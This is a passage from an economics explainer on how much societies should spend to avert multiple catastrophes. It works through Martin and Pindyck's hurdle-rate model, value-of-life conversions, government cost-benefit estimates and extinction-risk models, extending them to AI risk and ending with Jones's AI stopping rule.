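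In the two-period example from the first section, with η = 2, people would give up 33 percent of consumption to avert a disaster that is certain to halve later consumption. Martin and Pindyck's simplest illustration adds a second, separate disaster that is also certain to halve it. If society does nothing, later consumption falls to a quarter of its normal level and welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If people avert one disaster by giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods, welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 percent.

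The WTP rises from 33 to 40 percent because the remaining disaster will make people poorer, and poorer people value an extra unit of consumption more. This is the effect of background risk, meaning the other catastrophes that remain possible. But the WTP to avert both disasters is 60 percent, less than the 80 percent you get by adding the WTPs for each one.

Suppose it costs 35 percent of consumption to avert each disaster. Each project passes the ordinary test, since 40 is more than 35.

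| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 |
| Avert one | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting exactly one disaster, and it doesn't matter which. Averting one removes the background risk it posed alongside the other, so the WTP to avert the other drops back to 33 percent, which is less than the cost.

### How the full model works

In the full model, consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a rate g. Disasters of type i arrive at random, λᵢ times a year on average and independently of the other types, and each permanently cuts consumption to a random fraction zᵢ of its previous level. With CRRA utility, expected welfare over all future time is

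welfare = 1 / [(1 − η)R], where R = ρ + (η − 1)g − Σ λᵢ(E[zᵢ^(1−η)] − 1).

R works like a discount rate. Growth raises it, because richer people have less need of extra consumption, and each type of disaster lowers it by making the future poorer. Eliminating one type sets its λ to zero and raises R to a higher value, Rᵢ. The WTP is the sacrifice that leaves welfare where it was:

(1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) = Rᵢ / R.

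With η = 2 and both ρ and g at 2 percent, R would be 0.04 without any disasters. Under Martin and Pindyck's loss distribution, a disaster that strikes on average once in fifty years and destroys on average a sixth of consumption lowers R by 0.005, to 0.035. The WTP to eliminate it is 12.5 percent. If there are also six other kinds of disaster, and all seven together lower R to 0.0264, the same 0.005 is a larger share of R and the WTP rises to 15.9 percent.

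Background risk lowers the WTP by leaving less consumption for a disaster to destroy, and raises it by making each unit of consumption more valuable. The second effect is stronger when η is above 1. In the 2014 version of the paper, Martin and Pindyck show background risk lowering the WTP when η = 0, where an extra unit is worth the same to everyone. People would pay 30 percent to avert a sure 60 percent loss of later consumption, but only 20 percent if an unavoidable disaster will also halve what they have.

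### Benefits add and costs multiply

To compare sets of projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each WTP and each cost into a proportional change in utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

B measures the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K the cost of doing so. It follows from the formula for R that Bᵢ = λᵢ(E[zᵢ^(1−η)] − 1)/R. Since every B has the same denominator, the benefit of averting several catastrophes is the sum of their B values. Costs multiply, because each tax takes a share of whatever consumption the others leave. Society should therefore choose the set of catastrophes that makes this ratio as large as possible:

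V = (1 + ΣB) / Π(1 + K),

where Σ adds up the B values in the set and Π multiplies the (1 + K) terms. Doing nothing gives V = 1.

Suppose society is already going to avert catastrophe 1. Averting catastrophe 2 as well increases V only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

The right-hand side is the hurdle rate, which would be 1 in an ordinary cost-benefit test. In one of their examples, η = 3, the WTPs are 60 percent for catastrophe 1 and 20 percent for catastrophe 2, and averting catastrophe 2 costs 10 percent. The benefit-cost ratio for averting catastrophe 2 is 2.4, but the hurdle rate is 6.25. Once catastrophe 1 has been averted, people would pay only 4.3 percent to avert catastrophe 2, less than the 10 percent it costs.

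In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the hurdle for the next project rises only because the first project removes background risk. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) gives the example of asteroid defense, which becomes less valuable once a separate policy has ended the threat of catastrophic climate change. Martin and Pindyck also attribute the higher hurdle partly to people being poorer after paying for one project and feeling the next tax more, but K₁ doesn't appear in their formula. Each tax takes a fixed share of remaining consumption, and under CRRA utility a given proportional sacrifice is equally acceptable to rich and poor. If taxes added up instead of multiplying, each new project would take a larger share of what was left and the hurdle would be higher still, so Martin and Pindyck's assumption is more favorable to action.

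With log utility (η = 1), the two effects of background risk cancel and the ordinary rule is exactly right. In the two-period example, people would pay 29 percent to avert either disaster, whether or not the other existed. They would pay 50 percent to avert both, because the second 29 percent is taken from the 71 percent left after the first.

The ordinary rule is also nearly right for a few small projects, but not for many. Suppose there are hundreds of small catastrophes, each with a WTP of 2 percent and a cost of 1.5 percent. Society should avert 17 of them if η = 2, nine if η = 3 and six if η = 4. Small projects can also crowd out a large one. If η = 4 and many projects are available with a WTP of 1 percent and a cost of 0.5 percent, the formula implies that a project costing 5 percent needs a WTP of at least 8.7 percent.

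### Why choosing in order of merit can fail

Starting with the best single project and adding the next best until nothing more is worth adding can miss the best set of projects. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example in which η = 2. A large project costs a third of consumption and has a WTP of one half. Two small projects cost a fifth each and have a WTP of three eighths each. With η = 2, V converts directly into an equivalent permanent rise in consumption, after costs.

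| Projects carried out | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| One small | 28% |
| Large | 33% |
| All three | 37% |
| Large and one small | 39% |
| Both small | 41% |

The large project is the best single choice. A planner who starts with it will add one small project and then stop, since adding the other would reduce the total. But the best set is the two small projects alone, which the planner can reach only by dropping the large one. Together the small projects cost 36 percent of consumption, hardly more than the large one, and provide 20 percent more benefit (a combined B of 1.2 compared with 1).

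Ranking by the ratio B/K would have worked here, since the small projects have a ratio of 2.4 and the large one has a ratio of 2. It fails in another of their examples, where the first catastrophe has B = 8 and K = 0.4, a ratio of 20, and the second has B = 36 and K = 4, a ratio of 9. Averting only the second, which has the lower ratio, gives V = 7.4. Averting only the first gives 6.4, and averting both gives no more than that.

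In general, the planner has to compare every possible set of projects, which means 128 sets for seven catastrophes and 256 for eight, but a few rules can shorten the search. No project whose WTP is below its cost belongs in the best set. A project with both the highest WTP and the lowest cost always belongs if its WTP exceeds its cost. When η is very high, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

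### Seven catastrophes and some rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes, with ρ and g both set at 2 percent. They calculated the WTP to avert each catastrophe assuming the other six could still occur.

| Catastrophe | Arrivals per year | Average loss | Cost | WTP, η = 2 | Avert? | WTP, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
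| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

Every catastrophe passes the ordinary test at both values of η. Yet at η = 2 society should not avert the climate catastrophe or earthquakes, and at η = 4 it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Climate and bioterrorism have almost the same WTP at η = 2. At η = 4 the WTP for climate is more than twice as high, because greater risk aversion adds much more weight to rare, severe losses than to frequent, mild ones. The seven WTPs add up to 46 percent at η = 2 and 91 percent at η = 4, but people would pay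 only 34 and 44 percent to avert all seven.

With these numbers, choosing the wrong set does not reduce welfare very much. Following the ordinary rule and averting all seven would leave society worse off than the best policy would, by the equivalent of 0.9 percent of consumption at η = 2 and 1.9 percent at η = 4. Both policies are far better than doing nothing.

Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough. They found no estimates of the cost of containing a very deadly virus, so they guessed 2 percent. They converted its deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption using a multiple of five from their separate work on mortality. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one author's estimate of a 50 percent chance of an attack in ten years with others' estimates of about 5 percent. At the lower figure, the WTP at η = 2 would be about 1 percent, and the project would fail even the ordinary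 test. They gave bioterrorism the same arrival rate as nuclear terrorism. For climate, they took the middle of a 10 to 30 percent range for the damage and assumed prevention would cost twice as much as complying with the Kyoto Protocol.

The best data are on floods, storms and earthquakes, and cover 2,597 disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008. The study Martin and Pindyck used found a statistically significant effect on output ten years later only for the very worst of these disasters, but their model treats every loss as permanent.

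The table therefore demonstrates the method and is not meant as a guide to spending. The American Economic Association reported in 2015 that the method had yet to catch on among practitioners and suggested that accounting for all possible disasters might be prohibitively difficult.

### AI as an eighth catastrophe

Martin and Pindyck left out AI, along with nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology. AI is easy to add using their formulas, but the arithmetic below extends their example and is not a result from their paper. Suppose an AI disaster would permanently lower consumption but leave people alive, and that preventing it would cost 5 percent of consumption a year. Jones suggests in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending on this scale could be justified.

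Under the ordinary rule, the project is worthwhile if the WTP is above 5 percent. Suppose society is already averting the best set from the table, and that this set and its B values stay fixed. At η = 2, those B values sum to 0.451, so the hurdle rate is 1.451. K is 0.0526 for a 5 percent cost, so B for AI must be at least 0.076, which corresponds to a WTP of 7.1 percent. At η = 4, the B values sum to 3.778, the hurdle rate is 4.778, and the WTP must be at least 17.7 percent.

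Holding the set fixed is only a shortcut. An AI risk adds to the background risk for the other seven catastrophes, which raises their B values, so the planner should search the whole set again.

| Minimum WTP for AI protection costing 5% | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 5% | 5% |
| Other projects and their B values held fixed | 7.1% | 17.7% |
| Whole set searched again | 7.3% | 34% |

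The new search changes little at η = 2 but a lot at η = 4. As long as the AI risk remains, protection against storms also becomes worth buying and competes with AI protection.

A higher minimum WTP doesn't make AI protection harder to justify at η = 4, because the WTP for any given disaster is also higher. Under the full search, an AI disaster that destroys 20 percent of consumption on average is worth paying 5 percent of consumption to prevent if it would otherwise happen at least once in about 170 years at η = 2, or once in about 280 years at η = 4. Under the ordinary rule, the threshold falls to about once in 250 years at η = 2 and once in 1,400 years at η = 4. An AI risk of this kind near the survey estimates would easily justify the spending, but a much smaller risk could pass the ordinary test and still not be worth the money.

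### Reducing a risk without removing it

No known policy would remove the whole risk from AI. Martin and Pindyck handle partial protection by splitting a catastrophe into two independent types, only one of which the policy stops. If a policy removes a share s of the arrivals, its benefit is sB. When η is above 1, WTP falls by a smaller proportion than the benefit. At η = 4, people would pay 30.9 percent to eliminate the very deadly virus and 20.8 percent to halve its arrival rate.

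If the 5 percent spent on AI only halved the risk, B for removing the whole risk would have to be twice as high. With the other projects held fixed, the WTP to remove it entirely would then have to be at least 13 percent at η = 2 and 27 percent at η = 4.

How far society should reduce each risk depends on how costs rise. If each further reduction takes the same proportion of remaining consumption, society should generally avert at most one catastrophe in part, and avert each of the others either fully or not at all. If the first reductions are nearly free and the last ones prohibitively expensive, society should partly reduce every risk, and the hurdle applies to the last unit of spending on each. AI seems closer to the second case.

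One policy can also reduce several risks, so its benefits add up but society pays only once. Suppose the 5 percent AI program also prevented bioterrorism, for example by keeping AI systems from helping people make pathogens, so that society no longer needed the separate 3 percent program. At η = 2, again with the other benefits held fixed, the minimum WTP for the AI part would fall from 7.1 percent to 3 percent. Complete prevention of bioterrorism is a generous assumption, but the size of the change suggests that analyzing AI safety on its own could easily undervalue it.

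In the Martin and Pindyck model, society makes its choice once and pays forever. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, object that governments can spread their efforts over time, so that each year's decision is marginal even when the total is not. In their version, the yearly risk depends on something that accumulates, such as greenhouse gases or medical knowledge. In the long run it may be best to eliminate a threat, hold it at an intermediate level or ignore it. Greater damage favors elimination, and a higher discount rate favors neglect. Their version describes AI better, because the yearly risk from AI probably depends on both the systems' capabilities and the accumulated safety research. It also lets a government start small and adjust, while the original model does not allow for learning.

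### AI as a bonanza

Martin and Pindyck also apply their framework to bonanzas, their word for sudden events that raise consumption permanently. A research program, for instance, may make them more likely. Benefits still add and costs still multiply, so a project that makes bonanzas more likely has to pass the same kind of test as one that protects against disasters.

With η above 1, a bonanza is worth much less than avoiding a disaster of the same proportions. Suppose η = 2, ρ and g are 2 percent, and there are no other risks. People would pay 50 percent of consumption to avoid events that halve it once every fifty years on average, but only 20 percent for a project that doubles it equally often. Even if each bonanza made people infinitely rich, the project would be worth only a third of consumption, because utility has a ceiling.

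AI could produce both kinds of event, and in this model their effects on R add up. If AI causes some doublings of consumption and some halvings, it leaves people better off only if doublings are more than 2^(η−1) times as frequent as halvings. Doublings must be more than twice as frequent at η = 2 and more than eight times as frequent at η = 4. At η = 1, they need only be more frequent than halvings.

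Success with AI would also lower the WTP to avert other disasters. If AI raised ordinary growth from 2 to 10 percent, R would be about four times higher, and the WTP to eliminate the very deadly virus at η = 2 would fall from 15.9 to 4.5 percent of consumption, still more than the 2 percent cost. The WTP would fall because people would expect to be so rich that losing a sixth of their consumption would hurt much less.

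### When the cost is slower growth

The hurdle rate depends on treating costs as a tax on the level of consumption. In a footnote, Martin and Pindyck credit a referee with observing that the ordinary cost-benefit rule applies again if benefits and costs both affect the growth rate.

The reason is visible in the formula for R. Giving up x points of growth lowers R by (η − 1)x, and averting a catastrophe raises R by λ(E[z^(1−η)] − 1). The project is worthwhile if

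λ(E[z^(1−η)] − 1)/(η − 1) > x,

and no other catastrophe appears in this condition. Eliminating the very deadly virus is worth half a percentage point of growth a year at η = 2, and a full point at η = 4, whatever else society decides to do.

Martin and Pindyck consider it "much less reasonable" to model costs as lower growth, which is fair for vaccines or container inspections, since governments fund those from taxes. It is more reasonable for AI. If safety permanently slows AI progress, it lowers growth, and a planner can judge AI policy separately from policy on pandemics or climate. If safety requires a research budget, the hurdle applies. A temporary pause is closer to a tax, because afterward the economy grows at its old rate from a lower level than it would have reached.

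### Why extinction does not fit

Extinction would reduce z, the fraction of consumption that survives, to zero. When η is above 1, this would make the expected loss infinite, as in the previous section. Martin and Pindyck rule out infinite expected losses by assuming that z follows a power distribution, with density βz^(β−1), and that β is greater than η − 1.

The average loss under this distribution is 1/(β + 1), so that condition requires an average loss below 1/η. At η = 2, the average catastrophe must destroy less than half of consumption, and at η = 4, less than a quarter. At η = 5, the top of the usual range, Martin and Pindyck's climate catastrophe fails the condition because its average loss is exactly 20 percent.

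R must also stay above zero, which limits how often disasters can happen. In the 2014 version, Martin and Pindyck calculate that, at η = 2, a single type of disaster with an average loss of 40 percent cannot strike more than once in fifty years. Other disasters lower this limit. With their seven catastrophes in the background and η = 4, expected welfare is minus infinity unless an AI disaster with an average loss of 20 percent is rarer than about once in 200 years. The model therefore breaks down for AI risks well short of extinction, at levels that many researchers consider plausible.

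Even a survivable AI disaster might happen only once, for example if people abandoned the technology afterward. An appendix to the 2014 version covers disasters that can't recur. For a disaster that arrives at a rate of 0.02 a year and destroys a quarter of consumption on average, the WTP at η = 2 is 25 percent if it can recur and 14.3 percent if it can't.

Extinction also reverses the effect of background risk. If the dead have a utility of zero, as in Jones's models, a constant yearly chance of extinction works like extra time preference, because people may not survive to enjoy what they protect. An extinction hazard of 0.5 percent a year would lower the WTP to eliminate the very deadly virus from 15.9 to 13.7 percent at η = 2. Survivable disasters, in turn, lower the WTP to prevent extinction, because they make the future poorer and leave less to lose. The hurdle rates calculated above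 therefore can't be applied unchanged to a project that prevents extinction.

The effect of growth can also reverse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models AI risk as extinction and finds that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid even some very small risks. There, the WTP rises with the growth that AI makes possible, because extinction would destroy a better future. In the Martin and Pindyck model, faster growth lowers the WTP to avert the virus. An Australian Treasury lecture (2026), with case studies on AI and bioterrorism, also treats extinction as distinct from the risks economists usually analyze.

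## Counting deaths instead of lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck added deaths to their model in a 2020 paper, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021. One kind of disaster in the model lowers everyone's consumption. The other kind, such as a pandemic, kills a random share of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

To compare the two kinds of disaster, Martin and Pindyck need a utility level for the dead. Where Jones adds a constant to the utility function, they keep plain CRRA utility and work backward from the VSL. If the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, a death does as much harm as cutting a living person's consumption to a fraction

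ε = [1 + (η − 1)s]^(−1/(η−1))

of its old level. With s = 7, death is equivalent to an 88 percent cut at η = 2 and a 64 percent cut at η = 4. The equivalent cut is smaller at η = 4 because any given cut hurts more, while the VSL fixes how much a death hurts.

A disaster that kills a share ψ of the population does as much harm as a fall in everyone's consumption of

1 − [1 + (η − 1)sψ]^(−1/(η−1)).

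| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in consumption, η = 2 | Equivalent fall, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 88% | 64% |

At η = 2, killing 10 percent of people reduces utility 6.3 times as much as lowering everyone's consumption by 10 percent. For very small disasters, the ratio is s. Deaths are worse because the victims lose everything, while a modest fall in consumption takes away only the units people value least.

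Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper used a multiple of five for the virus, assuming a VSL of six times lifetime consumption. With that VSL, the later formula gives exactly five at η = 2 for a virus that kills 3.3 percent of people, the average in the 2015 paper. At η = 4 it gives 4.4, so the earlier figures somewhat overstated the harm from the virus at that value.

The conversion works less well for larger disasters. At η = 4, any fall in consumption of more than 64 percent counts as worse than death. Average US consumption was about $41,000 in 2017, so the threshold for an average American would be $14,600 a year, which is more than most people in the world consume. Martin and Pindyck say that most people would far rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die, yet under their formula that loss is worse than death at η = 4.

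### The price of ending pandemics

When pandemics can recur, the WTP to eliminate them is given by

(1 − w)^(1−η) = 1 + (η − 1)sD/(R + D),

where D is the average share of the population that pandemics kill each year. R is the discount rate from the previous section, less the growth rate of the population.

Martin and Pindyck set η = 3, time preference at 5 percent, consumption growth at 2 percent and population growth at 1 percent. In their milder case, a pandemic occurs every fifty years and kills 4 percent of people on average, so D is 0.08 percent. They add economic contractions that occur every 13 years with an average loss of 12 percent, which Barro and Ursúa estimated from historical data. The WTP to end pandemics is then about 10 percent of consumption, compared with 6.3 percent from the formula without contractions. The WTP rises to 18 percent if pandemics are twice as frequent and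 contractions are smaller but much more frequent. The whole 2018 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion, well under 0.1 percent of consumption.

These figures depend on s, and lowering it from 7 to 3 roughly halves them. But even s = 7 may undervalue lives. To check that 7 is reasonable, Martin and Pindyck multiply it by forty years of undiscounted consumption at $41,000 a year, which gives $11.2 million. The model, however, discounts those years, at a rate of 8 percent without contractions. A life is then worth 7/0.08, or about 88 years of consumption at the present level. That is $3.6 million, about a third of the figure from their check.

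Growth also lowers the value of preventing deaths in this model, which matters for AI. The VSL stays at seven times lifetime consumption, so it doubles when people become twice as rich. But at η = 2, doubling wealth cuts the utility of an extra dollar to a quarter, so each death reduces utility by half as much as before. If growth rose from 2 to 10 percent a year, the 6.3 percent WTP would fall to 2.2 percent.

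In Jones's models, the dead have a utility of zero, so richer people lose more by dying. If the VSL starts at seven times consumption and η = 2, doubling consumption raises the VSL more than fourfold. In some estimates, the VSL rises more slowly than income, which is closer to Martin and Pindyck's assumption. But that assumption implies that a death in a richer world is a smaller loss, which few people would accept.

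### What standard government methods support

Governments need much less theory to make a case for preventing catastrophes. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at 10 percent from AI and about 3 percent from engineered pandemics. He puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent. Together these imply a 17 percent risk over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes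 within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year program that would cost about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Part of the program | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefense | $176 billion |
| Monitoring of US water for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
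| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

They assume that the program lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, the present value is $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, $517 billion, goes to people already alive, so the program's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations count for nothing.

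These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the VSL is $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, twenty times the cost.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk, which is a judgment not based on data. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other cautious inputs, the program would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The risk figures are also imprecise, since Ord's 10 percent for AI includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which would not involve 5 billion deaths.

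The AI part costs so little that a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The pandemic part has firmer support because it doesn't depend on predicting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion, by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programs cost.

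Shulman and Thornley think longtermism would add little to this policy. A policy based only on longtermism would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. They also argue that it would make people only slightly safer, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, safer research and pathogen monitoring would each cut a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent if used alone, but adding the second to the first removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

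They leave longtermists the smaller job of persuading people to pay for measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures.

The argument about diminishing returns is convincing for research budgets and monitoring, but less convincing for slowing down AI, which Shulman and Thornley include among the burdens a strong longtermist policy would impose. If delay is the only way to remove much of the risk, a government that counts future generations could choose a very different policy from one that doesn't.

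### Where the VSL stops working

The program above costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. Researchers usually estimate the VSL from risks of around 1 in 10,000, so applying it here requires a modest extrapolation. Jones extrapolates further in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* by applying a $10 million VSL to a 1 percent risk.

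The VSL is a price for small changes, so it doesn't account for how people who buy a lot of safety become poorer as they pay, which makes each further sacrifice hurt more. To see the size of this effect, suppose the dead have a utility of zero, η = 2 and s = 7, and people adjust their consumption for the rest of their lives. With current consumption set to 1, utility is 8 − 1/C. The most someone would give up to remove a risk p is 7p/(1 + 7p) of consumption, which is Weitzman's formula with L = 7. The least that person would accept for taking on a new risk p is the rise in C from 1 to the level that satisfies (1 − p)(8 − 1/C) = 7.

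| Risk of death | Value at a constant VSL | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% | 58% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 350% |
| 12.5% | 88% | 47% | no amount is enough |
| 50% | 350% | 78% | no amount is enough |

For a 1 percent risk, the three measures are close. At 10 percent, people would pay 41 percent of their consumption to eliminate the risk but would want to be four and a half times as rich before accepting it. People can't pay more than they have, but there is no such limit on the compensation they might require. Because utility has a ceiling, no amount of wealth is enough to compensate for a risk above 12.5 percent when η = 2, or above 4.5 percent when η = 4.

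People who already face the risk of a natural pandemic have to decide what to pay to reduce it. AI developers, by contrast, create a danger and expose others to it. If people have a right not to be exposed, the relevant figure is the compensation they would demand for accepting the danger, and using WTP instead favors the developers.

Martin and Pindyck warn that someone might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but the one estimate they cite is far below the VSL. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour used data on health and health insurance spending to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million, which is more than most people have to spend, and a WTP to avoid certain death of only $447,000.

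The same problem appears when economists add up the value of lives across a whole population. At the usual VSL, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck accept that such totals overstate what society would pay when very many lives are at stake. They find that even with s at 2 or 3, the WTP to end pandemics is 4 to 9 percent of consumption.

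### When everyone dies together

The pandemic formula depends only on the average share of people killed each year, not on how the deaths are distributed. It therefore values averting a yearly 0.1 percent chance that everyone dies the same as averting the certain death of one person in a thousand every year. Most people would see a difference, because in the second case the victims have heirs and humanity continues.

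The model counts some of the loss to later generations. It compares the actual population with the one that would have existed without the disaster, and that gap includes the victims' unborn descendants. But it also counts them for ordinary deaths, so extinction gets no extra weight. Martin and Pindyck justify giving the dead a utility that depends on consumption partly by pointing to the money they leave to their children, but after extinction no one would be left to inherit it.

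In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain formally why dying together could be worse than dying separately. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies next year's utility by (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two dangers are interchangeable. Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by (1 − m)(1 − M)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, m and b cancel and only M is left, because children can continue a family line after individual deaths but not after extinction.

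How much the difference matters thus depends on how much people care about future generations, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) concluded that lay opinions may be relatively unstable.

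Opinions about priorities seem firmer. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China. Respondents thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but people thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their answers.

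*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered US voters in which a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if the country might lose its lead to China. Those voters were willing to give something up for safety, but none of these results measures how much people would pay for it, in dollars or as a share of income. To estimate that, economists still have to extrapolate from the small risks people take at work and on the road.

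### Other extinction risks in the background

Growiec and Prettner draw a paradoxical conclusion from their formula. Because M works like time preference, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely should care less about the future and invest less in protecting it, including in measures against extinction.

The effect is easiest to see when one extinction risk can be removed and another can't. Suppose consumption is constant, η = 2, time preference is 1 percent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If h is the yearly hazard that a policy would remove and b is now the background hazard that would remain, the WTP satisfies

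1/(1 − w) = 1 + 6h/(ρ + b + h).

The table gives the WTP to remove a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The last column counts only people alive now, who also have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year from ordinary causes.

| Background extinction hazard, per year | WTP, future generations counted | WTP, only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 13% |
| 1% | 22% | 12% |
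| 5% | 9% | 7% |

Saving humanity from an asteroid is worth less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterward. The effect is weaker for people who count only their own lives, because they don't expect to live long enough to face much of the background risk.

But eliminating a greater threat entirely is still worth more. With no background risk, the WTP is 35 percent of consumption to eliminate a hazard of 0.1 percent and 75 percent to eliminate a hazard of 1 percent. The paradox applies to reducing a larger danger by a fixed amount, or to investments that would pay off only if people survive. Growiec and Prettner allow for this by making an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. In their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction.

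The paradox is also too small to explain much of the present neglect. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI over a century is about 0.1 percent a year. Economists usually set discount rates in models of the whole economy near 5 percent, and experiments on individuals find an average of about 33 percent. Adding 0.1 percentage points to either would change few decisions. Ord's estimate of a 3 percent risk from engineered pandemics also reduces the value of making AI safe only slightly. With that risk present, removing a 10 percent AI risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by 9.7 percentage points instead of 10.

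Background risk to consumption has the opposite effect when η is above 1. In the two-period example, the WTP to avert a halving of consumption rose from 33 to 40 percent when a second disaster was added, because that disaster would leave people poorer. A 50 percent chance that everyone dies before the second period would instead lower the WTP to 25 percent, because it reduces the chance that anyone will benefit from the protection and doesn't make anyone poorer.

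The effect of poverty on the WTP to prevent deaths is less settled, because it depends on how the model values a death. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of dying before the second period, with η = 2 and s = 7. People would pay 26 percent of consumption to remove that risk, both in Martin and Pindyck's model and in one with Jones's constant. If later consumption is also certain to halve, the WTP rises to 32 percent in Martin and Pindyck's model, where a death reduces utility more when people are poor. With Jones's constant it falls to 17 percent, because poorer people have less to lose by dying and find the payment harder to bear.

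Martin and Pindyck find that economic contractions account for a third or more of the WTP to end pandemics, and that pandemic risk accounts for about 13 percent of the WTP to end contractions. Both findings therefore depend on how they model death. Their formula treats the dead as people who live on a small fraction of their former consumption and become even poorer in a later contraction. If the formula instead gave the dead a fixed utility, contractions could not hurt them, and pandemic risk would slightly lower the WTP to prevent contractions.

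## Jones on how much extinction risk AI growth is worth

Weitzman, Martin and Pindyck put a price on removing dangers that bring no benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023), a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, instead asked how much danger people should accept in exchange for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. It has a stopping model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, and an adoption model, in which society makes a single, permanent decision about whether to have the AI.

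### The stopping rule

Suppose that running advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and that humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount c every year, and the dead have a utility of zero. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−hT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT) and c₀ is consumption today.

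Running the AI a little longer raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also destroys everything with probability h, an expected loss of h × u(c). Society should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)].

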